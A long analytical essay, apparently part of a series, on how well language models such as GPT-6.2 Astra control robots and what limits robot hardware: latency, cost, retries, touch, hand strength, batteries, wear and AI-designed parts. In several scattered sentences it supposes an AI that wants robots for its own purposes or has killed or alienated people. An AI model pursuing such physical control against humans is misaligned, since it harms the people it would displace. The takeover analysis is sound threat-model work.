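A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 2,051, and π0, which led the index in October 2024, rates about 1,250. That lead of about 800 points means odds of 10 × 10, or 100 to 1, so GPT-6.2 Astra should nearly always beat π0, though this doesn't mean GPT-6.2 Astra completes 100 times as many tasks.

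For two years, the leading controller's odds of beating π0 doubled roughly every five months. Since September, they have doubled about every five weeks. But this faster rate depends heavily on two models released eight days apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which account for 281 points of the recent rise.

Language models that are better at coding are usually also better with robots. Among the 21 models in the index, the rank correlation between the two skills is 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This fits the idea that much of a model's skill with robots comes from its general ability.

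GPT-6 Astra was also very good at learning unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% on a set of abstract games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester. Working out how an unfamiliar robot moves is a similar problem, though objects in these games don't slip or bend.

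The newest top models do much better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to 13 models released before October and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above it and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 190 points above it. By the formula, those margins multiply the odds by about nine for Astra and about three for Fable.

Successive models from the same company show that coding ability and robot control can improve at very different rates. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Playground believes that labs are training their models specifically for robots, but its public data isn't enough to confirm this.

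Percentiles probably overstate the puzzle a little, because a model near the top of a coding ranking can improve a lot and pass only a few other models, which makes its coding gains look small. But when Playground also adjusted for Artificial Analysis's broader index of intelligence, GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the trend.

A third possibility is that vision and spatial reasoning improved faster than coding, with or without robot data. GPT-6 Astra was already good at 3D modelling when it came out, and Williams recounts that this first made people wonder whether it could control robots. I think general ability explains most of the ordering among models and something more specific helped the latest leaders, though a precise split would be hard to defend. Tests on robots with unusual bodies would help clarify this, because training on common arms should be less useful there.

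All three explanations support the control claim, since none involves new hardware. They differ on whether a future AI would get the skill automatically.

### Slow and expensive

The average wait for the next prediction on Ember-0 fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra, 量子位 reports. These waits add up, and in the simulated RoboDojo tasks run by the SenseTime team, the computing took 55 minutes on average, while the standard limits allowed between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement.

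Walking is worse. The Galbot team had GPT-6 Astra guide a humanoid over an obstacle course in fine detail, and a 30-second run took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulator had to freeze the robot mid-stride during the calls, and the robot still failed to reach the goal in all five attempts.

Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second. The language models they tested made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first. It is therefore more practical to leave balance to a small, fast controller. When the real G1 walked to its table, for example, GPT-6 Astra chose when to turn or step, and the manufacturer's software moved the legs.

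A stationary arm can usually wait for its next command, but its surroundings may change in the meantime. In a simulated kitchen that keeps running while the model computes its next action, GPT-6 Astra monitored a frying egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. By the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred.

A model ten times as fast would cut the time the real G1 took to pick up the toy from 75 and 88 minutes to about 14 and 17, because thinking took up about 90% of the time in its trials. That would still be much slower than a person, who could do it in a few seconds.

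The cost of a finished job also depends on how often the robot fails. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, then

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

Playground reports that the top language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, at a cost of $115 in model use per completed task. That implies about $11.50 per attempt. At a success rate of 90%, the same attempt would cost

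$11.50 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $13

per completed task, with no change in the price of computing. Playground expects the leading model to reach about nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years.

Failures often cost more than the computing. Suppose a person spends $5 worth of time tidying up after each failure. At a 10% success rate, there are nine failures for every success, which adds $45 to the cost of each completed task. At 90%, failures add about 56 cents.

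Better success rates alone wouldn't make such a robot cheap to run. Playground's figure of 30 minutes per completed task implies about three minutes per attempt. At $11.50 per attempt, that is about $230 an hour, several times what most factory workers earn. Computing would also have to get cheaper, or a smaller model would have to do more of the language model's work. Sharing the work saved some computing in Galbot's RoboDojo runs, where GPT-6 Astra used about 12.5 million tokens (the units of text and image data that models process) per attempt with π0.5, compared with 22.6 million alone.

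An AI that wanted robots for its own purposes might not care about wages, especially if it already controlled a lot of computing power. It would still have to decide whether that computing power would be more useful for something else.

### What retries can and can't fix

Long jobs punish small error rates. If a repair takes 100 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole repair with probability

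0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Now suppose that it notices every failure and can try each failed step once more, with the same 99% chance. A step then goes wrong only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The chance of finishing the repair becomes

0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The robot now finishes 99 repairs out of 100 instead of 37, even though its hands are no more precise than before. A controller that checks its work can therefore make up for a lot of imprecision.

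Retries do help this much in some simulations. The SenseTime team gave GPT-6 Astra up to ten times the usual number of movements to finish a task, and its success rate on RoboDojo rose from 28% to 82%. On a set of 80 humanoid tasks, without any notes from demonstrations, its successes rose from 65 to 79. Its success rate on long navigation tasks rose only from 21% to 29%, partly because it couldn't take back a wrong guess that it had reached a goal.

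The calculation assumes that the robot notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the chance of finishing the 100-step repair drops from 99% to about 60%. GPT-6 Astra often misjudges its own work. In one simulated task, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the peg had never gone through the handle. In another, after putting away a laptop and a pair of headphones, it went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand. The team also cites a test in which vision-language models judged whether delicate assembly work had succeeded. The best model scored 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

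Retrying also works only when the failure is recoverable. A robot can't re-pour liquid it has spilled, and a real arm that hits the table may trigger a safety stop that ends the job. Two of the three plug trials on one arm ended with a collision fault that GPT-6 Astra couldn't clear.

Finally, retrying helps only if the next attempt could succeed where the last one failed. A robot that drops a screw may well hold on to it next time. But in the plug trials, one arm's cameras could barely see the pins or the socket, and its joints couldn't reach the positions that would have given a better view. Another hundred attempts from the same position would probably have failed for the same reason.

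## Where the robot's body sets the limit

A better controller can't give a robot a sense of touch when its cameras can't see a plug, and it can't stop a gearbox from wearing out. Teleoperation is still the best way to tell these hardware limits from software failures, because it replaces the control software with a person, who is a very good controller.

### What people can do through a robot

If a person can do a task by remotely controlling a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that task. But a failure doesn't show that the body is inadequate, so teleoperation gives only a lower bound on what a body can do. It also doesn't account for wear, since a hand that folds one shirt on video may break by the fiftieth.

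With today's equipment, that lower bound is probably well below what the robots' bodies could do. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of what people lack when they drive robots. They get no information about forces at the robot's wrists and no sense of touch, and they can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that they can place things to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is accurate enough to fold towels but far too imprecise to start a screw.

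People have still done skilled work through machines. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that operators have used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures, perform surgery and handle radioactive material. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale. People can do very fine work this way with hardly any sense of touch if they have a good enough view. For many years, the most widely used surgical robots gave almost no force feedback, so surgeons learned to judge the pull on a thread by watching the tissue stretch.

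But surgical and underwater robots are both built for specific jobs, and people arrange the work to suit them. Operating theatre staff change the surgical robot's instruments, and engineers fit underwater equipment with connectors that a robot can join. These examples suggest that machines can do skilled work, but they are weaker evidence that one general-purpose robot could do many kinds of it.

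In part 5 of his series on the AI industrial explosion, Binder describes a Wall Street Journal trial of 1X's NEO, in which an operator in a headset had the robot load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. An operator also used an early NEO to cook a steak dinner this way. When language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the two robots have different hands, but it suggests that much of the G1's trouble came from how it was controlled. Binder notes that the household videos show no heavy or forceful work, such as digging or using power tools.

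A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that a superintelligence could do almost at once anything a person can do today by teleoperating a robot. The reader's reasoning is that people get good at controlling an unfamiliar robot within hours, so an AI that did no better would hardly count as superintelligent. It might do more than a person can, because it could read every joint sensor directly and watch several cameras at the same time. But it still couldn't sense anything the robot has no sensor for.

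### Touch

Touch is the sense robots most obviously lack. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 receptors for light touch in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. There are several kinds, including some that respond to steady pressure and others that detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Inference Magazine mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and one from Unitree with 94.

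Brooks illustrates how much dexterity depends on touch with two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles several matches, fails to pick one up off the table and takes four times as long. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, so a robot with no sense of touch would be worse off.

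Brooks also argues that the lack of touch makes robots hard to train. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers already knew how to record each signal in a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems drew on decades of telephone research, which had established what parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody can yet record what a fingertip feels and play it back to someone else. A video of hands at work therefore leaves out much of the information the worker was using, and Brooks thinks robots trained on such videos won't become dexterous. He predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

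Brooks's training argument has weakened since he wrote it. He pointed to a set of challenges from Holson, which included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Binder reports that within months the company Physical Intelligence showed robots doing most of these tasks with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, although a harder set from Holson has not been done. Coding agents can also attempt a new job without recordings of touch. GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded a T-shirt and tied a knot using arms with no sense of touch.

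Brooks's point about the sensors themselves has held up better. Cameras can replace touch when the robot has a clear view, but not when its own fingers hide the part it is holding. Newman (2026) reports in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. Other sensors might help. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, drew a comparison with self-driving cars, which add lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

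### Strength in a small space

Robot hands are also weak. According to figures from the newsletter Construction Physics, quoted in Inference Magazine, an average man can lift at least 40 kilograms off the ground, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow dexterous hand only 4. The man uses both hands, so the fair comparison is with at least 20 kilograms per hand. Robonaut 2 is also an old design, which flew to the International Space Station in 2011.

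Some industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms, according to Binder, but it is hard to fit that strength into a finger. A motor's torque depends on the magnetic force across the surface of its rotor and on the rotor's radius. If every dimension halves, the surface shrinks to a quarter and the radius to a half, so the torque falls to about an eighth.

Take a motor that gives 0.3 newton-metres, about enough to drive a small arm's shoulder through a 100-to-1 reducer. Shrinking it to a quarter of its size in every dimension divides its torque by 4³, or 64. With the same reducer, a fifth of the torque lost to friction and a finger 8 centimetres long, the force at the fingertip is

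0.3 ÷ 64 × 100 × 0.8 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 4.7 newtons.

That is slightly less than the 4.9 newtons that each of two fingers must apply to hold up a dry half-litre bottle of water. A healthy adult can pinch with about 70 newtons.

A higher gear ratio would give more force, but the finger would move more slowly and give way less easily when it hit something. Designers can instead put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as human muscles do, but the cables can stretch and fray. This physical trade-off applies to any human-sized hand that uses electric motors. It matters much less for a two-fingered gripper, which can use one larger motor for both fingers, and not at all for an arm with a welding torch on the end.

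### Batteries

McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* points out that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to 12. A bigger battery only partly solves this, because the legs use more energy carrying the extra weight. If a walking robot uses 500 watts on average, an eight-hour shift takes 4 kilowatt-hours. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, typical of a lithium-ion pack, that requires a 20-kilogram battery.

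Short battery life is mostly a nuisance in a factory. If a robot works for two hours and then charges for one, three robots can do the work of two that never stop, and swapping batteries wastes even less time. The latest robots from Agility Robotics charge faster and work longer between charges, according to Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*. Robots on wheels can carry heavier batteries, though Newman notes that they can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

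Energy is a bigger problem in the scattered places that Lee worries about, such as telephone poles and remote mines. Even there, a robot could plug into a lorry or a generator, as builders' tools do.

### Wear and repair

Lee says a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years, while a prototype robot needs repairs after a few days. Hands seem to wear out first. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a robot company that bought hands from the leading supplier, Inspire Robots, and found that some broke after about 50 lifts of a 5-kilogram load. Inspire called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load.

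A more typical figure comes from Dong Qinpeng, head of research on AI-driven robots at the warehouse robot company Geek+, who told Yicai that hands from the leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand would last one to two months. These were fairly simple hands with few joints. Two-fingered grippers are durable but can't pick up everything in a large warehouse, so Geek+ chose a three-fingered hand as a compromise.

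Measured reliability figures for whole humanoids are hard to find, but the city of Beijing has set targets for 2028 of more than 2,000 hours on average between failures and a design life of over five years (程, 2026, *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住”*). For industrial arms, Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, quotes makers' claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, though he doubts that customers see such reliability.

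| Machine or part | How long it lasts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost hand lifting 5 kg | about 50 lifts in the worst cases | One customer; the maker disputes that it is typical |
| Simple hand from a leading maker | 300,000 to 500,000 grasps | A warehouse robot company |
| Whole humanoid | over 2,000 hours between failures | Beijing's target for 2028 |
| Industrial arm | 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures | Makers' claims |

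So even if humanoids meet the target, they will fail 20 to 50 times as often as makers say industrial arms do. Most of today's humanoids presumably fail more often than the target allows.

Recent endurance trials are too short to tell. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, summarises one in which two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts for eight hours without a reported malfunction. That is only 16 hours of robot work. If failures are random, even a robot that breaks down every 5.3 hours on average has a

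*e*^(−16/5.3) ≈ 5%

chance of getting through 16 hours without one. To show by the same standard that a robot runs for 2,000 hours between failures, Xiaomi would need about 6,000 hours of robot work with no failures. Neely also describes a trial by AgiBot in which six humanoids worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai shop. Four finished. One couldn't stock shelves, and another couldn't get past a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop. These sound like failures of control rather than broken parts.

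Part of the gap between humanoids and arms comes from the number of joints. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* argues that even very reliable parts fail often in total when a machine has so many of them. If joints fail independently and any one failure stops the robot, then

time between robot failures = time between failures of one joint ÷ number of joints.

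Suppose a six-jointed arm fails every 60,000 hours, and only because of its joints. Each joint then fails every 360,000 hours. A humanoid with 29 such joints in its body and 20 in each hand, or 69 in all, would fail about every 5,200 hours. Beijing is aiming for only 2,000 hours, so the parts in humanoids are probably less reliable than those in arms, though more experience could improve them. Automation World's own figure of about 200 joints, which is far too high for most humanoids on sale, would lower the result to 1,800 hours.

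How much breakdowns matter depends on who does the repairs. If a robot fails every 2,000 hours and each repair takes ten hours of work, repairs add 0.5% to the total work. If it failed every week, after 168 hours of continuous running, they would add about 6%. Robots that could repair each other could therefore tolerate frequent breakdowns, provided they had spare parts. But repair is on rung 4 of the ladder of physical work, and today's robots mostly can't do it.

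As long as people do the repairs, the cost of repairs can hold back even a simple machine. Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well six years ago, and the company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more work to make them reliable, people still had to maintain them, and profit margins were thin.

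Lee also doubts that anyone knows how to manufacture something that heals like a cut finger. Researchers are trying, and *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) covers tendons made with liquid metal and grippers that recover from damage when heated. But a robot doesn't need to heal if it, or another robot, can unscrew a broken finger and fit a new one. The Inspire hands cost under 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. At 50 lifts per hand, that is $28 a lift. If a hand at that price lasted 300,000 grasps, each grasp would cost less than half a cent.

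### Getting by with worse hands

Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one, but argues that most work doesn't need one that good. His main evidence is people who manage without fully working hands. Amputees farm, weld and work in construction with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by eye, and people born without arms have learned to fly planes with their feet. Binder also suggests imagining a day's tasks done in mittens. Most would be slow and clumsy but still possible.

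The match experiment fits this reply as well as it fits Brooks's argument, because the woman with numb fingertips did light the match. A human worker who took four times as long would lose most of their wages, but a robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed and runs 24 hours a day would still do three-quarters as much as a person on an eight-hour shift.

But people with prosthetic hooks have advantages that robots lack. The hook's cable runs to a harness around the shoulders, so users can feel how hard it is pulling, and many still have one natural hand. Their arms and backs also last for decades. These examples are good evidence that a clever controller can do a lot with crude fingers, but they don't show that it can overcome mechanical wear.

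Many jobs don't need fingers. People need hands to hold a drill or a welding torch, but engineers can bolt the same tool to a robot arm. Binder lists machines that already do the skilled part of several fiddly jobs. An automatic screwdriving station can detect a crossed thread from the torque, and ultrasonic welders can splice wires. A person typically still brings the parts and holds them in position, but that takes much less dexterity than doing the whole job by hand.

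Companies can also change the work to suit the machine. Brooks himself points out that soft packaging for online orders and suction-cup grippers have developed together, and that suction cups now pick up soft packages faster and more easily than any other method. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could probably do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. *Toward deep automation* goes further and calls humanoids needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for advanced manufacturing, citing a robot hand priced at €110,000.

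Some robot makers have already settled for hands simpler than a human's. Boston Dynamics gave each hand of its Atlas humanoid three fingers, one of which works as a thumb. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* quotes Alberto Rodriguez, who directs the robot's behaviour, as saying that Atlas can grasp almost anything the team gives it. But grasping an object is easier than using it, and Rodriguez has an interest in praising his company's robot.

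Repair is harder to redesign because so much existing equipment suits human hands. Binder proposes swapping out a whole faulty unit and fixing it on a bench elsewhere, as airlines and data centres often do. New equipment could have connectors that a machine can join and guide pins that line up its parts. Such equipment would take years to spread, and the old equipment would need repairs in the meantime.

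### How much of the work needs hands

Part 5 also contains Binder's estimate of how much work needs hands. It assumes an economy devoted to producing more of itself, without restaurants or most other services. He looks up the remaining occupations in O\*NET, an American government database that breaks each job into activities. He weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to do them. The table gives the results as shares of all labour, with manual work divided by type of job.

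| What the work requires | Share of labour | What Binder would use |
|---|---|---|
| No body, because the task disappears or someone could do it remotely | about 53% | Software |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% | Sensors, with an AI at the controls |
| Inspecting, measuring and reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones and quadrupeds that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% | Arms, simple hands and wheeled carriers |
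| Manual work outdoors | about 10.5% | Rugged construction robots, mostly not yet built |
| Manual installation and repair | about 6% | Roughly humanoid robots |

The evidence for operating machines is good. Waymo's driverless taxis run in more than ten American cities, and mines increasingly use driverless lorries. Factory work also looks feasible, since existing arms and grippers can make most of the movements it requires. The outdoor figure depends much more on Binder's judgement that ordinary engineering could produce the missing machines.

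The method may understate manual work because it counts activities rather than hours. If a welder spends 80% of the day on four manual activities out of ten listed, weighting every activity equally makes the job appear only 40% manual. The categories also separate things that people do together. A mechanic often finds a worn bearing by turning it and feeling how much it moves, which is both inspection and handwork.

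The data also describe American industry in 2017, when factories in Asia assembled most of the world's phones and much of its other electronics. A robot economy would need a lot of electronics, so it might need more fine assembly than American industry did. But its factories would be designed for robots, which would reduce the need for hands.

Correcting these errors could move the manual share well away from 33%. That would change how many robots such an economy needed, but not which jobs they could do.

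Even a small share of work that only people can do can block a lot of production, as in Lee's example of the 1% of a job that needs a person on site. Binder replies that people could fill such gaps. If they still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But this depends on people being willing to work, and an AI that had killed or alienated them would need robots for those tasks too.

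### The jobs left over and the robots nobody built

Binder guesses that a few per cent of the tasks would defeat today's machines, and that robots could do a larger share only awkwardly. The hardest tasks are those done by feel where the robot can't see, such as joining a connector behind a flange or reaching a fastener inside a cabinet. GPT-6 Astra failed at an easy version of this when it tried to push a plug into a socket with a poor camera view and no sense of touch. A laboratory hand can already work by touch alone, according to DSIAC's *Highly dexterous robot hand can operate in the dark just like humans*, but Newman's point about fragile sensors suggests that such a hand may not last in a factory.

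Cables are also hard for robots. Cars and other machines contain bundles of wires called harnesses, and people still assemble nearly all of them by hand. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because wires bend unpredictably and almost every design is different. Much of the difficulty is predicting how the wires will move, so better controllers should help more here than with blind work. Binder's last group is the most dexterous handling, which requires strength, speed and touch together in one small hand.

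For much of the other work, the machines may be missing because nobody had a reason to build them. No company sells a general-purpose construction robot, and Binder argues that until recently one would have stood idle because no controller could run it. Its parts already exist. Boom lifts raise workers to high places, small demolition robots drive around building sites, and some industrial arms are sealed against the heat and dirt of a foundry. Combining such parts into a reliable machine would take a lot of work but no new science. The same goes for humanoids that can dig or use power tools, since today's makers mostly design for homes and shows.

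Yicai's report supports this explanation for some of the wear in hands. Inspire originally gave some of its hands hard plastic shells, because researchers rarely treated them roughly, and switched to metal when customers began fitting them to working robots. AgiBot only began choosing some of the main parts for its G2 factory robot in early 2025. When the G2 started work in a tablet factory that December, the company had to fix dozens of problems with the robot's hardware, software and communications. Because these parts are so new, they should improve quickly.

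The explanation is less convincing for touch and dexterous hands. Factories have wanted better grippers for decades. Brooks points out that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of gripper with two parallel fingers, but that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Customers would have paid for such a hand even without much intelligence to control it, at least for fixed assembly jobs. The founders of the hand start-up Kyber Labs told Koetsier that the best hands cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and "break all the time", though the founders have an obvious interest in criticizing their competitors.

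Cotra asks whether $100 million would be enough to build a great robot hand, or whether nobody knows how. The history of jointed robot fingers suggests that a lack of money hasn't been the only obstacle, and that engineers still don't know how to build a hand as strong, sensitive and durable as a person's. But most of the work in Binder's table doesn't need such a hand.

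## How an AI could improve the robots it has

An AI could start improving a clumsy robot by correcting its positioning errors in software, then add a camera or a different gripper, and leave new motors and new bodies for later. The early changes are cheap and mostly make a robot more accurate. Making a robot stronger or longer-lasting requires new parts, which someone has to build and run for long enough to find out how they fail.

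The table lists the main improvements from easiest to hardest. The times are rough estimates for a workshop that can buy ordinary parts.

| Improvement | What it adds | What someone has to buy or make | Time for one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Accuracy, if the error stays the same | A printed target or a measuring probe | Minutes to hours |
| Cameras and force sensors | Accuracy when the error changes; warning of a jam | Off-the-shelf sensors, brackets and cables | Hours to days |
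| Grippers and tool changers | A better hold and new kinds of task | Printed or machined parts and a small motor | A day to a few weeks |
| Jigs and rearranged workplaces | Room for the robot to be inaccurate | Guides, clamps and trays, sometimes a redesigned product | Days to months |
| Replacement joints | Strength, speed and working life | Motors, bearings and precision reducers | Weeks to fit, months or more to test for wear |
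| New bodies | Any of the above, plus a different shape or reach | Nearly every part, and often a new controller | Months to years |

### From recalibration to new bodies

A robot's software calculates the gripper's position using the length of each link and the zero point of each joint, so small errors in these numbers put the gripper in the wrong place. To recalibrate, the robot moves to a few dozen positions while a camera or probe measures where the gripper is. Software then adjusts the numbers until the calculated positions fit the measurements.

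GPT-6 Astra can already do some related work. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes how Lingxiao Guo gave the model camera footage and movement records from a real robot. The model calibrated the cameras, estimated the scene's physical properties and rebuilt the scene in a simulator.

Recalibration can't fix an error that keeps changing, such as the sag when an arm picks up something heavy. A camera on the wrist can help because it shows where the gripper is at that moment. A force sensor in the wrist detects what a camera may miss, such as the rise in force when a plug catches on the edge of its socket.

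A new gripper can also be cheap. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes one made almost entirely of 3D-printed parts, with foam pads on its two fingers, an off-the-shelf servo motor to close them and an iPhone 13 Pro as the main sensor. A person can record demonstrations with a handheld version, so the camera has the same view of the fingers in training and in use. A tool changer, which locks different tools onto the wrist, lets one arm switch from a gripper to a screwdriver in seconds.

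Engineers can also change the workplace so that errors matter less. A jig, for example, holds a part in a known position or guides a tool. If a hole has a funnel-shaped guide that is 5 millimetres wider than the peg on every side, an arm that is 4 millimetres off can still get the peg in. Changes to the workplace can also partly make up for a robot's lack of strength. Binder notes that a person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and he suggests that a robot could clamp itself to a heavy weight on wheels.

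Most jigs suit only one job, and Binder reports that setting up an industrial arm for a job costs several times as much as the arm. But much of that money pays for engineers, whose work an AI could do.

Joints are harder to improve because each one has to carry the weight of those beyond it. Take the arm that lifted the water bottle, whose shoulder could supply about 24 newton-metres for a load of 21. An elbow motor that is 1 kilogram heavier, 30 centimetres from the shoulder, adds

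1 × 9.8 × 0.3 ≈ 2.9 newton-metres,

which uses up nearly all the spare torque. A stronger elbow therefore soon requires a stronger shoulder and then a stiffer frame, and by that point the AI is designing a new body, a job that took AgiBot most of a year with its G2.

### What a camera can correct

Suppose a joint turns half a degree too far on an arm half a metre long. The tip misses its target by

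500 × 0.5 × π/180 ≈ 4.4 millimetres,

which is enough to miss a screw hole.

A wrist camera with a 60-degree field of view, held 10 centimetres from the hole, covers a strip about 115 millimetres wide. If the image is 1,280 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.09 millimetres. The controller measures the gap between the screw and the hole, moves the arm to close it, and measures again. If each correction removes 80% of the remaining error, a 4.4-millimetre gap shrinks to 0.9 millimetres after one correction and about 0.2 after two.

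Friction may prevent the joint from doing any better than that. It holds the gears still until the motor pushes hard enough, and then they tend to jump. If the smallest movement the joint can reliably make is 0.05 degrees, the tip can only stop at points about 0.44 millimetres apart, so it may end up 0.2 millimetres from the target however good the camera is. The correction still removes about 95% of the original error, which is enough for most screws. Bearings need more precision, because they often have to fit their housings to within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

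The correction also gets harder once the parts touch, because they can jam or they can block the camera's view of the gap. In tests that 虎嗅网 describes, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20.

A camera doesn't make the arm stronger or faster. It can show that the tip is sagging under a heavy box, but the controller can't lift the tip back up if the shoulder motor is already at full torque. A 100-gram camera at the end of the arm also adds about 0.5 newton-metres to the shoulder's load. The arm has to stop or slow down for each correction. A small vision program might need a tenth of a second each time, while GPT-6.2 Astra would need about ten seconds.

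Wear gradually undoes the gain in accuracy. As the gear teeth wear down, the joint develops play, meaning the arm can move a little while the motor stays still. With 0.2 degrees of play, the tip can wobble by about 1.7 millimetres, and the controller may be unable to hold it steady.

### The design loop

Engineers improve parts by repeatedly diagnosing what went wrong, designing a change, making the new part and testing it. Diagnosis and design consist mostly of studying data, calculating and drawing, so a more intelligent AI could do them much faster. Making a part still takes machine time and often a delivery, and a test has to run long enough for faults to appear.

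OpenAI went through most of this loop in the autumn of 2026 to make a small device for talking to Codex, its coding agent. According to *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, two employees worked on it as a side project. GPT-6 Astra chose the components and designed the case, circuit board and software in under a week, and nobody edited its designs directly. A contract manufacturer then built a small batch of prototypes in under a month. If design took one week and manufacturing took four, designing the device instantly would have shortened the whole process by only a fifth.

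The device would also need several more rounds of review and changes before mass production. GPT-6 Astra hadn't always allowed for what the manufacturer could make, how precise the parts had to be or how they would go together. A robot joint would be even harder, because it has to carry heavy loads for years.

Better models should make fewer of these mistakes. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* describes work on teaching models to help engineers with tasks such as preparing drawings. 凤凰网 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.875 on a test of reconstructing mechanical parts and tracing circuit connections, compared with 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra. If a better model gets a part right in two rounds instead of five, it saves three rounds of manufacturing and testing, which is far more valuable than finishing the drawings a few days sooner.

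Automated factories could speed up the manufacturing step. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*, reports that Bob McGrew's start-up Arda has raised $232 million. McGrew wants to build "a fully automated version of Shenzhen in West Texas". Shenzhen is a Chinese city known for its dense network of electronics factories. The Texas project is still an ambition, but the defence company Anduril already uses Arda's factory AI.

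Parts that break sooner take less time to test for durability. A robot hand that closes every two seconds makes about 300,000 grasps in a week, which is about as many as some hands from leading makers survive. A gearbox that should last 40,000 hours would take about four and a half years to test under normal use.

Testing many copies of a robot at once can reveal random failures quickly, but not failures from gradual wear. If breakdowns are random, 100 robots running for 60 hours provide as much evidence as one robot running for 6,000. But if a gear always wears out at around 3,000 hours, all 100 robots will pass the 60-hour test. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads, heat or dust, though these conditions may also cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

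An AI might be able to put robots to work before it knows how long their parts can last. If a type of gearbox has survived 3,000 hours in tests, the AI could replace every gearbox at 2,000 hours and keep testing a few for longer. This would use more gearboxes, but it would let the robots start work years earlier.

### Hardware that AI has already designed

AI systems have designed many robot parts since 2025, and some of the parts have worked on real machines. The clearest gains come from simple tools. In *RobotSmith* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), one AI model proposed a tool and another criticised it. A search program then adjusted the tool's dimensions and the robot's movements in simulation.

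On nine tasks, such as flattening dough and filling a bottle, a simulated arm succeeded 50% of the time with tools designed by RobotSmith and 2.8% with its ordinary gripper. With tools from a library of existing 3D models, it succeeded 11% of the time, partly because many of them were awkward for a robot to hold. RobotSmith could avoid this problem by designing, for example, a flat board with a handle instead of a rolling pin. Success fell to 5% when the team relied on the AI's first plan for using the tool, without the search program.

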